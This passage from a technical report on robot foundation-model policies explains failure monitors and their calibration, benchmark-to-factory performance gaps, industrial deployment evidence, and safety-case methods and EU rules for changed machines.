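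*Predicted consequences.* The monitors above judge a movement by what the robot has done so far or by what is happening inside the policy. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what will happen if the robot carries out its next planned movements. One network checks the current camera images for signs of failure. A second uses the planned movements to predict how the first network's internal representation of the scene will change. The monitor raises an alarm if the signs of failure are strong enough in either the current or the predicted scene. When Liu and colleagues replaced the planned movements with ones from another run, the second network's predictions became less accurate, so they depend on the movements as well as the scene.

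ReAP achieved a *balanced accuracy* of 77% to 87% in four simulated settings and 71% to 90% on three real tasks, including folding cloth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A score of 80% could mean catching 90% of failures with false alarms on 30% of successful runs, or catching 65% with false alarms on 5%, a difference that matters to a warehouse. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the test doesn't show whether a response would have helped.

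### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. Many developers choose it by *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from past results so that new ones exceed it at most a chosen share of the time. For the parcel robot, it could work like this:

1. Run the finished monitor on 39 successful cycles that played no part in its training.
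2. Record the highest score in each cycle.
3. Sort the 39 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the permitted share of false alarms, say 5%, and calculate (39 + 1) × 0.95 = 38, rounding up if necessary.
5. Use the 38th score, say 0.71, as the threshold.

If the next successful cycle resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the new ranking. Two of these places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/40, or 5%. This limit holds for any distribution of scores.

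The 5% is an average over all the sets of 39 cycles the developer might have collected. There is about a 9% chance that the set actually collected gives a true false-alarm rate above 10%. Small sets can't guarantee 5% even on average. With ten cycles, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11, or about 9%, so Agia's chair test, which used ten successful runs for calibration, couldn't guarantee 5% this way.

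The method also requires the rule for computing scores to be fixed before calibration. Darwish and colleagues used the same successful runs to define normal behaviour and to set the threshold, so they call their 5% a nominal target, not a guarantee. When they used separate runs for the two steps, the guarantee applied, but the lowest detection rate among the four VLAs fell from 87% to 76%.

More importantly, the guarantee covers false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures, because it is calculated without any failed runs. A monitor that produced random numbers could have the same guarantee and catch only about 5% of failures. Developers could instead calibrate on failed runs to bound the share of failures the monitor misses, but the bound would hold only if new failures resembled the old ones. That condition is harder to meet, since robots can fail in ways nobody has recorded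 yet.

Even the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds when conditions change. It requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cycles would not change their joint probability. Suppose the warehouse starts receiving glossy bags that the robot handles well but that raise the monitor's scores. Only 5% of the old successes exceeded the threshold of 0.71, but half of the new ones might. Conformal prediction does not detect this shift, and recalibrating requires successful cycles with the new bags.

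*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift of this kind. A monitor modelled on *SAFE*, with its threshold set to produce 5% false alarms on one set of runs, raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on tasks held back for testing.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that keeps its promised rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the parcel robot fails in 20 of 1,000 cycles, and the monitor catches 90% of failures and misfires on 5% of good cycles:

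| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed cycles | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Successful cycles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. At 360 cycles an hour, the robot would raise about 24 alarms an hour, and staff might soon learn to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8%.

As the policy improves, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If the robot failed in 20% of cycles, 82% of the alarms would be real, but if it failed in 0.5%, 8% would be. Many tests don't show this effect because they use equal numbers of failed and successful runs, as in the chair test and the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues. In such a test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

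### Does acting on an alarm help?

A monitor that predicts failures accurately may not prevent them, because the prediction may come too late or the robot may have no useful response. Even if the monitor does prevent failures, interrupting good runs may do more harm than the failures would have. Ordinary tests can't settle whether a monitor helps, because each run happens only once. If an operator stops the robot, nobody knows whether it would have recovered by itself.

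A simulator makes it possible to try different responses from the same state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the robot and its policy at regular points during 1,562 simulated runs, 262 of which failed. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these points, either letting the policy carry on or using a script that froze the arm, lowered and released any object it was holding, drew the arm back and returned control to the policy.

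They counted a moment as recoverable if the robot had at least an estimated 50% chance of finishing in the remaining time. In one main test, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of those runs had a recoverable moment if the policy carried on, but 34 did if the robot could use either response. In the other 32, neither response was likely to work at any of the saved points, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped only with a better response or a fresh start. The script could also do harm. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, using the script reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable moment from 51 to 41 out of 87.

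A robot can also stop and restart the task. To judge whether this is worthwhile, the researchers gave each reset a penalty of 1 and set the time taken by a typical successful run at 0.1. In their simulations, every failure was a timeout with a penalty of 0.23, so an alarm could save at most that much. A false alarm in the OpenVLA-OFT test added about 1.24, which is the penalty for the reset and the new attempt minus the time saved by ending the good run early. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from five failures caught at the very start.

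At the observed failure rates of 11% to 14%, even a monitor that detected failures perfectly would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had barely moved for a while, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only after 60% of the allowed time. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and it would have been worth using only at 1.0% or lower. Acting on its alarms raised the loss per completed task, measured in resets, from 0.30 to 0.38.

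Standard measures of detection and timing didn't reveal the problem. The real monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not clearly reduce losses, compared with never intervening, in any of 15. Part of the reason is that failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a simple clock could separate them perfectly from successful runs, but only once the runs were over and it was too late to act. On the early part of each run alone, the gripper monitor's chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one dropped from 98% to 64%.

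These results show that a monitor can predict failures accurately without preventing them, but they don't show that monitors are useless. When the policy failed more often, the monitor modelled on *SAFE* reduced losses in three of six tests. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the added losses from acting on alarms to between a third and a thirteenth, but acting on them still had no clear benefit in the main tests. The simulated failures were also unusually mild, since they only wasted time. In a warehouse, a failure may crush a parcel or jam the belt.

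For the parcel robot, the value of an alarm depends heavily on the response. Suppose each failure needs a two-minute rescue, but the robot can prevent it by restarting the cycle, which takes 10 seconds. In the 1,000 cycles above, the 18 real alarms would save 33 minutes if they all came in time, and the 49 false ones would waste 8 minutes. If only one real alarm in four came in time, the savings would shrink to 8 minutes and the false alarms would cancel them out. If a person had to spend two minutes checking every alarm, the false ones alone would take 98 minutes. The warehouse should therefore choose the response first and then set the threshold to suit it, rather than start with the 5% false-alarm rate that researchers often use.

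### Safety monitors and task-failure monitors

A *safety monitor* is designed to detect danger to people, while a *task-failure monitor* is designed to detect signs that the robot won't complete its task. *SAFE*, despite its name, is a task-failure monitor. If an arm passes 10 cm from a worker's head and then puts the parcel on the belt, the run counts as a success for a task-failure monitor. Training on more runs labelled by task outcome won't fix this, because the near miss will be labelled a success.

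Task-failure monitors and safety monitors also need different thresholds. If a task-failure monitor misses a bad grasp, somebody has to pick up a parcel, so it makes sense to limit false alarms first. Somebody may be injured if a safety monitor misses a person, so its developers need a bound on missed dangers, which the usual conformal calibration on successful runs doesn't provide.

A monitor becomes part of a safety function once the risk assessment relies on it to protect people, for example to stop heavy parcels from falling on them, whatever its developers call it. On the parcel robot, the whole chain from sensor to stop would then need Performance Level d. The robot's maker would have to specify which dangers the monitor detects and how quickly, show that the response leads to a safe state, and establish the PFHD of the equipment. The monitor would also have to keep working when the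 policy fails. That is difficult for *SAFE*, the progress probe and OGAM, because they read the policy's internal signals and produce nothing useful if the computer running the policy freezes.

A good detection rate doesn't replace any of this. If a dangerous situation arises once every 100 hours (an illustrative figure) and the monitor misses 10% of them, it misses one every 1,000 hours. If its misses were held to the limit that Performance Level d sets for dangerous equipment failures, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of these situations. None of the tests above had enough failures to demonstrate such a rate, and none measured danger to people.

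As with a learned person detector, the rated scanner should therefore remain the device that stops the arm for people. The monitor may slow the arm or restart a cycle to save parcels, but it must never be able to cancel the scanner's stop. It should also act through the robot's ordinary controls. If each of its 24 alarms an hour opened the contactors that cut the power, the contactors would open nearly twice as often as the 25 times an hour assumed earlier, and their mean time to dangerous failure would fall from 100 years to about 50.

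## From benchmark scores to work on the factory floor

The warehouse managers buying the parcel robot will probably see a benchmark score before they see the robot move a parcel. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare their policies, usually in simulation. The best policies now succeed in over 95% of runs on the most popular benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs). However, success rates drop sharply when researchers move the camera, start a conveyor or run the policy on a real production line, so a high score is a poor predictor of how well the robot will perform at a working site.

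### LIBERO and what it leaves constant

LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023, is a set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It has four groups of ten tasks. One group varies the positions, one the objects and one the goals, and the fourth contains longer tasks. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of the tasks and then usually run each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. OpenVLA, a VLA from 2024, succeeded in 76.5% of them, and several newer models exceed 97%.

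These scores are so high partly because the test closely resembles the training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both use the same instruction, objects, background and definition of success. Only the starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be a test in the training trailer, with the same parcels in almost the same places.

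Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the scenes to test whether the policies had learned the tasks or memorised the movements. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot. The robot made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. It could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

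*LIBERO-PRO* tests robot policies after moving the objects or slightly changing the task. Policies that had succeeded in over 90% of ordinary runs failed in nearly all of the changed ones. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, with a 38% success rate on one group of tasks after the objects moved, while OpenVLA and the older π0 never succeeded.

### Changing one condition at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* is more useful for diagnosis because it changes seven conditions separately. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models this way. The table shows the success rates of four of them, with an unweighted average of the seven changes in the last row:

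| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Camera position or angle | 60% | 16% | 66% | 4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 63% | 72% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 73% | 59% |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 68% | 80% |
| Image noise | 77% | 79% | 76% | 25% |
| Layout of objects | 77% | 70% | 70% | 34% |
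| Average of the seven | 73% | 56% | 63% | 46% |

Ordinary LIBERO scores are an unreliable guide to how the models rank after the changes. UniVLA beats π0-FAST by nearly ten points on the ordinary benchmark but trails it by 17 points on the changed one.

Camera position matters a great deal in a warehouse, where a worker may knock the mount while cleaning it. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 60% of the time after camera changes, compared with 17% for a version without one.

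The policies seem to cope fairly well with new wording, partly because they ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the soup. Ignoring instructions would do no harm in a parcel robot that only empties trailers, but it would in one that has to put small boxes on the left belt today and the right belt tomorrow.

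Newer models lose less of their performance when test conditions change. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO runs and, without further training, in 80.03% of *LIBERO-Plus* runs. Its failure rate still rose sixfold, from about 3% to 20%. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of *LIBERO-Plus* runs, about two points more than π0.5. The ΔWAM model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a new starting pose, the change that had caused most of the 2025 models to fail, but it still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene.

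### Blind comparisons on real robots

Simulated changes include only what the benchmark's developers thought of. *RoboArena* (2025) uses real robots instead and lets evaluators choose the tasks and surroundings. An evaluator runs two policies one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which is which, and records which did better. A statistical model combines these preferences into a ranking. After more than 600 comparisons of seven policies, the ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a single site.

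*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) extended the idea to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories, in September and October 2026. It compared five VLAs with three general-purpose AI agents on several kinds of robot. In a separate test, each VLA received the same 100 demonstrations of each task before its trials.

The ranking of the policies depended heavily on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all rankings are identical, and found a value of 0.24. They call this weak agreement, but it may be no better than chance. Random rankings give an average *W* of 1 divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.25 if the figure compares all four robots in the study. The ranking without extra training also poorly predicted the ranking after it. Buyers who pick the best policy on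 one arm and then train it for another may therefore do no better than if they chose at random.

A policy can also rank first without being good enough to use. One that succeeds 40% of the time beats one that succeeds 20%, but neither is reliable enough to unload a trailer. On the humanoid Unitree G1, no policy completed any of the five tasks, and the best got 23% of the way through on average.

### Deadlines and moving belts

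LIBERO also gives the robot more time than a production line would. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds conveyors, deadlines and tight fits. The robot has to take parts from a moving belt, put them into slots on another belt that stops for only 1.5 to 2.5 seconds at a time, or do both.

The spacing and speed of the parts determine how often one arrives. If they are 25 cm apart on a belt that moves at 5 cm/s, one arrives every 5 seconds, which gives the robot 720 opportunities an hour. *Good-part throughput* counts only the parts that it places correctly:

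good parts per hour = 3,600 × correctly placed parts / observed time in seconds

Throughput on a moving belt differs from throughput at a stationary bin because the robot can't try again for a part it misses. Someone further down the line has to deal with that part.

Sung and colleagues tested five policies trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks. None completed any of its 360 runs. On one partial score, the policies got 11% to 12.5%, but that score also counts parts that were already in the right slots at the start, so a robot that did nothing would have scored 12.3%. Four of the five policies scored less than that, probably because they knocked some of those parts out of place.

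The policies had never trained on a conveyor, so these results show how little LIBERO skills carry over, not how well the same networks could learn industrial work. Sung and colleagues tested π0.5 with the difficulties added step by step to find out where its performance drops. Its success rate fell from 97% to 43.8% over the first four steps, then to 2.1% when it had to handle several objects instead of one, and finally to zero.

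They also trained π0.5 to control a real arm that moved three parts from a conveyor to a tray. One version learned from 95 real demonstrations and simulated industrial tasks, the other from the same real demonstrations and ordinary LIBERO tasks. With the belt at 3 cm/s, the industrial version placed 35% of 72 parts and the LIBERO version 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 5 cm/s, they placed 24% and 4%, a much clearer advantage for industrial training data. If parts arrived every 5 seconds on the slower belt, the better version would place only 250 of 720 parts an hour, and someone else would have to place the other 470.

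An October 2026 test in *Long-WAM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of speed. A Unitree G1 had to pick cups off a conveyor, with 20 trials per policy at each of four speeds. Two of the policies were *world-action models*, which learn to predict future video as well as the robot's movements.

| Policy | LIBERO | Belt at 3.0 cm/s | Belt at 7.5 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 15% | 0% |
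| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 75% | 0% |
| Long-WAM | 99.5% | 100% | 90% |

The three LIBERO scores are within three points of each other, while the results on the faster belt range from 0% to 90%. Twenty trials are enough to establish a difference this large, but not to show that Long-WAM is reliable, since its true success rate at 7.5 cm/s could be as low as 72% (at 95% confidence).

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory and computing speed. A single image shows where a cup is but not how fast it is moving. Long-WAM also receives earlier images, and it calculates each set of movements in 107 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 244 for Fast-WAM. At 7.5 cm/s, a cup travels 0.8 cm in the shorter time and 1.8 cm in the longer one, which is enough to spoil a grasp if the policy doesn't allow for it. On a belt moving at 50 cm/s (an illustrative speed), a parcel would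 travel 12 cm during the longer delay.

The Long-WAM team ran this comparison itself and may have tuned its own model more carefully than the others. Long-WAM is also far from mastering moving objects in general. It had the best result in a simulated benchmark for them, but only at 34.9%.

### A packaging cell in Erlangen

Siemens has published one of the few detailed accounts of a VLA in a working factory. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt et al., 2026) describes adapting π0.5 to one job at the company's plant in Erlangen, Germany. One robot arm had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and put it into a cardboard box beside the product. A second arm pressed down anything that stuck out so that the box could close flat.

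The team first practised in a laboratory cell, where it recorded about 900 demonstrations. It then recorded another 2,535, or about 10 hours of movement, during about two weeks on the factory floor. It started with a few neatly arranged bags and made the pile more realistic in stages, moving on only when the policy succeeded in at least 70% of test runs. The data included 242 examples of recovery from mistakes, such as picking up two bags at once.

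For the final tests, the team put 30 bags in the bin and gave the policy one minute for each. Zhu and colleagues write that the success rate "did not meet expectations". They report each kind of failure as a share of all failures, but not the overall success rate. In each of the two fully realistic trials, the shares are multiples of one thirteenth (7.7%, 23% and so on), which is consistent with 13 failures per trial and a success rate of roughly 57%. Twenty-six failures would produce the same percentages and a success rate of only 13%, but that seems less likely for a policy that had just passed the 70% threshold on easier piles.

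In 65% of the failed runs, part of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. The policy grasped several bags in 23%, failed to insert the bag fully in 15%, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15%. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

Many failures began with a poor camera view. The wrist camera viewed the box from an extreme angle, with much of it out of sight, and small accessories were hidden under the manual. The team suggests using the second arm's wrist camera for another view.

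Delay caused problems during the demonstrations and again when the policy controlled the arms. Operators who saw the arm respond late tended to overcorrect, so the policy learned from jerky movements. Under the policy's control, the arms moved smoothly and accurately only after the team had the computer calculate the next movements while the arms were still making the current ones.

The team also had to adapt the job to the policy. People shake the bag to settle its contents, but π0.5 has no memory of how many times it has shaken the bag, and operators found the movement hard to demonstrate consistently. The robot therefore only lifted the bag and let gravity partly settle the contents. Fixtures held the bin and the box in place, and extra lamps kept the light constant. These measures made the factory cell more like a benchmark, but the policy still failed on a large share of the bags.

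### An hour without a fresh start

In the Erlangen tests, someone removed the bag after every attempt, successful or not. The company behind *Habilis-β* instead let its robot work continuously for an hour and helped only when it got stuck. Besides the simulations described earlier, the company ran a real test in which a humanoid picked one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box passing on a conveyor. The bins held more than 100 objects in random piles.

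| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | Interventions per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate demonstrations | 19 | 78 | 20% |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous work | 79 | 38 | 68% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Separate demonstrations | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous work | 63 | 46 | 58% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous work, sped up | 124 | 26 | 83% |

In *play*, operators moved objects around without a set task. The recordings of continuous work ran straight from one task into the next, so the policies also learned from the untidy situations left by the previous task. Training on both kinds of data quadrupled π0.5's output without changing the model, though the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

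These figures come from a company's test of its own product. The best policy needed help every 2.3 minutes. If each intervention took 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), an attendant would spend 13 minutes of every hour helping the robot. Staff also reshuffled the bins after five interventions in a row and refilled nearly empty ones once the robot had failed three times. One hour is too short to show what happens after a week, and the table doesn't compare the robot with a human packer.

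The European project by Memmesheimer and colleagues followed its cleaning and library robots for much longer, with two on-site evaluations of each. The people deploying each robot proposed measures, and a panel of experts in robotics, interaction, safety and economics agreed on a final set. The measures differed between sites and phases, so the results can't be used to calculate a general rate for converting laboratory scores into field performance. Such a rate probably doesn't exist, because policies rank so differently even from one robot arm to another.

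### What companies have disclosed

Companies mostly publish totals. Robotics & Automation News reported a company figure of 800,000 boxes a week for Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots. The figure does not include the number of robots, the hours they worked, or how often people helped them. The same total could involve 800 rescues by staff a week, if a robot needs help once per 1,000 boxes, or 40,000, if it needs help once per 20 boxes.

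Companies disclose much less about humanoids. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment newsletter's reading of Agility Robotics' stock-market filing, reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales in the first half of 2026. The filing lists nine committed facilities and three robots at the company's best-known customer. A single related party has also ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, or $300,000 each, with deliveries due in 2027. Revenue is a useful check on announcements because auditors and regulators look at it, but it doesn't show how many hours the robots worked or how many containers they moved.

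The newsletter also cites Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot. About 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but Zhou estimates that the number actually working is in the low thousands and says buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

If trials succeed, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

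Figure, another humanoid maker, has published a success rate, though for homes instead of factories. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This company-reported rate is more informative than a total because it includes the failures, but it leaves out speed and whether the robots could work a full day.

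None of these figures separates out remote help. If an operator in another city takes over the arm for ten seconds to free a stuck parcel, that parcel is counted like any other. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of boxes together with robot-hours and the numbers of on-site and remote interventions.

### Why performance falls

Distribution shift is the best-documented cause of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on the factory floor. *LIBERO-Plus* changes one condition at a time, so the drop from 97% to 60% after a camera change can be attributed to the camera. On a real site, several conditions change at once, and their combined effect isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

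Errors also compound over long runs. A LIBERO run ends after one task, but a trailer may hold 1,000 parcels. A robot that succeeds with 99.5% of them still fails with five, and a parcel that jams the belt affects everything behind it. The chance of an unbroken run shrinks as the run gets longer, even if the robot handles each object as well as before. In *LIBERO-Industry*, however, the robot also got worse at handling each object. π0.5 succeeded 44% of the time with a single object, but transferred only 18% of the objects when there were several. The lower chance of an unbroken run can't explain this drop, because the average share of objects transferred would still have been 44%.

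*Resets by people* also hide part of the problem. Suppose a bin contains 30 bags, three of which the robot can never pick up. If somebody removes each bag after one attempt, the robot succeeds with 27 of 30, or 90%. If failed bags stay in the bin and the robot chooses at random, it will fail about 12 times before it has picked the other 27, a success rate of about 70%. After that, every attempt fails until somebody removes the three remaining bags.

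*Selected trials* can make a technology look better than it is, even when every published figure is accurate. If five of ten pilot projects reach 99%, customers abandon the other five at 80%, and only the successful customers agree to publicity, every published figure will be 99%. Box totals have the same bias because robots at abandoned sites stop adding to them. The Erlangen study is valuable partly because Siemens published a disappointing result.

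*Hardware wear* has the least evidence. Simulated robots don't wear out, and a one-hour run is too short to show wear. At 360 picks an hour, a suction cup that lasts 100,000 picks (an illustrative figure) would fail after about 278 hours. Wear can also cause distribution shift. A loose camera bracket changes the view, and a worn joint introduces position error. An error of that kind, at about 0.6°, cut the success rate of Kim's simulated gripper to 50%.

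*Integration faults* arise between components that work well separately. Many simulations pause while the policy calculates its next movement, but a real conveyor keeps moving. When Huang and colleagues let a simulated robot keep moving during the calculation, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 91.8% to 76.4% and LingBot-VA's fell from 92.2% to 46.7%. Long-WAM's fell by only 0.2 points. The networks were the same in both tests, so the loss came entirely from how they were connected to the robot.

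The parcel robot's maker can estimate how much each cause contributes by comparing two sets of runs that differ in only one respect:

| Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Trailers like those in the training data, and new ones |
| Compounding | The first 50 parcels of a trailer, and the last 50 |
| Resets by people | Runs where staff clear every failure, and runs where they leave it |
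| Selected trials | The trailers in the published result, and all trailers that arrived |
| Hardware wear | New suction cups, and cups near the end of their life |
| Integration faults | The policy's commands on the robot, and its commands for the same recorded images on the developer's computer |

The second comparison works only if the parcels at the front and back of the trailer are similar. If loaders put the heavy boxes in first, the robot may do worse at the end for that reason alone.

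### Do larger models close the difference?

Many developers expect these problems to shrink as models get larger and train on more data, and results from *LIBERO-Plus* and Figure support this expectation. On *LIBERO-Plus*, the best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 failed in about 27% of the changed runs, and a year later the best model in *ΔWAM* failed in 12%. Figure's model trained with the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 56% of the household trials, compared with 9% for the model trained without them.

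Large general-purpose models also help robots plan. Huang and colleagues combined Long-WAM with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which divided each household task into steps and gave Long-WAM its next instruction. In simulation, the success rate on unfamiliar multi-step tasks rose from 6.1% to 35.0% without further training. In *RoboColosseum*, general-purpose agents did about as well as VLAs built for robots, though none completed tasks reliably.

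But size explains only some of these gains. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, uses essentially the same large network, but it succeeded in 60% of runs after a camera change, compared with 1% for OpenVLA. The difference came from the training method and an extra camera. π0.5 quadrupled its hourly output in the *Habilis-β* test with different training data and no extra parameters. On familiar single-step tasks, adding GPT-6 Astra as a planner raised Long-WAM's success rate from 67.9% to 85.6%, but making Long-WAM update its movements more often raised it almost as much, to 84.4%, without a planner. More frequent updates didn't help on tasks with several steps, so the gain there did come from the planner.

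More computation can also make a robot too slow. When Huang and colleagues gave Long-WAM eight times as much visual history, it did better on long tasks, but its calculation time rose from 107 to 341 milliseconds. A cup on the faster belt moves 2.6 cm in that time. Better hardware will reduce the delay. A large model can also plan slowly while a smaller one controls the arm, as in the combination with GPT-6 Astra.

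Larger models will therefore probably keep reducing the losses from distribution shift and poor planning, and they have improved quickly since 2025. They will help less with worn suction cups, badly placed cameras and success rates that depend on somebody clearing the bin. In Erlangen, a better model might have learned to push the cable into the box more skilfully. But when the manual hid the cable from every camera, the cell needed another camera view or a way to move the manual.

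## Keeping the evidence valid when the robot changes

Suppose the warehouse accepts version 3.2 of the parcel robot's policy in March. By June the maker has released version 3.3, and the warehouse has moved the conveyor. Somebody now has to decide which of the old proofs and test results are still valid. This is much easier if the maker wrote down at the start what each proof or test was supposed to show.

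### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, and *evidence* is a record such as a measurement or test report. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions. Without an argument, test reports are of little help after a change, because nobody can tell which ones it affects.

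Part of a safety case for the parcel robot might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before anyone can reach it | Proof of the separation distance, braking measurements, Performance Level d for the stop | The distance is valid for any command the policy gives | The arm brakes more slowly than the proof assumes |
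| A stopped arm keeps hold of its parcel | Trials: 3,000 stops without a drop | At most 1 stop in 1,000 ends in a drop, with 95% confidence | The grip or the packaging changes |
| The robot works only in the conditions that the other claims assume | Tests of a rated monitor that weighs parcels and checks braking | The monitor stops the robot when a condition no longer holds | The monitor can't measure the condition that changed |

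Writing the case down also exposes weak points. If the robot stops 25 times an hour, one drop in 1,000 stops means a drop every 40 hours on average. The maker needs a better gripper or a further argument that nobody stands under a stopped arm. The promise to place 99% of parcels on the belt concerns performance, so it belongs in a separate document, which can have the same structure.

### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

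Two methods from the University of York provide templates for such arguments. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with a single learned component. AMLAS has six stages, shown here for a learned person detector that slows the parcel robot's arm early:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The detector must slow the arm when a person comes within 5 metres |
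| Safety requirements | It must find a stated share of people within a stated time |
| Data | The images must include crouching and half-hidden workers |
| Learning | Developers train the network and record why they chose it |
| Verification | Testers use images that played no part in training |
| Deployment | Testers try the detector on the robot and monitor its assumptions |

The second stage is often the hardest because it turns an everyday idea into something measurable. In one of the York examples, a car must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

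Applying AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS is also designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for policies that learn by trial and error, with a wheeled vehicle as the example.

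*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system in eight stages, from describing its operating context to verifying the finished design. The top-level argument has two branches, one for operation inside the stated context and one for outside it. For the parcel robot, the second branch would have to show that the robot recognises a trailer full of tyres as outside its context and then does something safe, such as stopping and calling for help. SACE covers only work done before deployment.

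UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, goes further by covering updates, field data, changes to the environment and new types of object, according to GlobalSpec. It requires a safety case built from claims, and supplies long lists of prompts about what the case should address. ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that these lists were written with road vehicles in mind, though many prompts also apply to other machines. The third edition, from March 2023, defines one kind of *safety performance indicator* more precisely, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*. These indicators measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use.

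None of these methods determines how safe a robot must be. SACE assumes that somebody has already defined this, and UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk, according to UL. A manufacturer could follow either carefully and still build a robot that is too dangerous.

### When is a changed robot a new machine?

All the evidence in a safety case comes from particular versions of the robot in particular settings. An adaptive robot's version changes with each update, and its setting changes whenever the warehouse finds a new customer. European law has a threshold above which a change to a machine makes a new conformity assessment necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, calls such a change a *substantial modification*. Four conditions must all be met:

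1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine therefore needs either guards or protective devices that require changes to its existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

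A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on these duties if their change might affect compliance.

The fourth condition excludes many changes that make a robot more dangerous, but *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) leaves it out when summarising the definition. The EU's AI Act has a separate definition without this condition. Under that Act, an unforeseen change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

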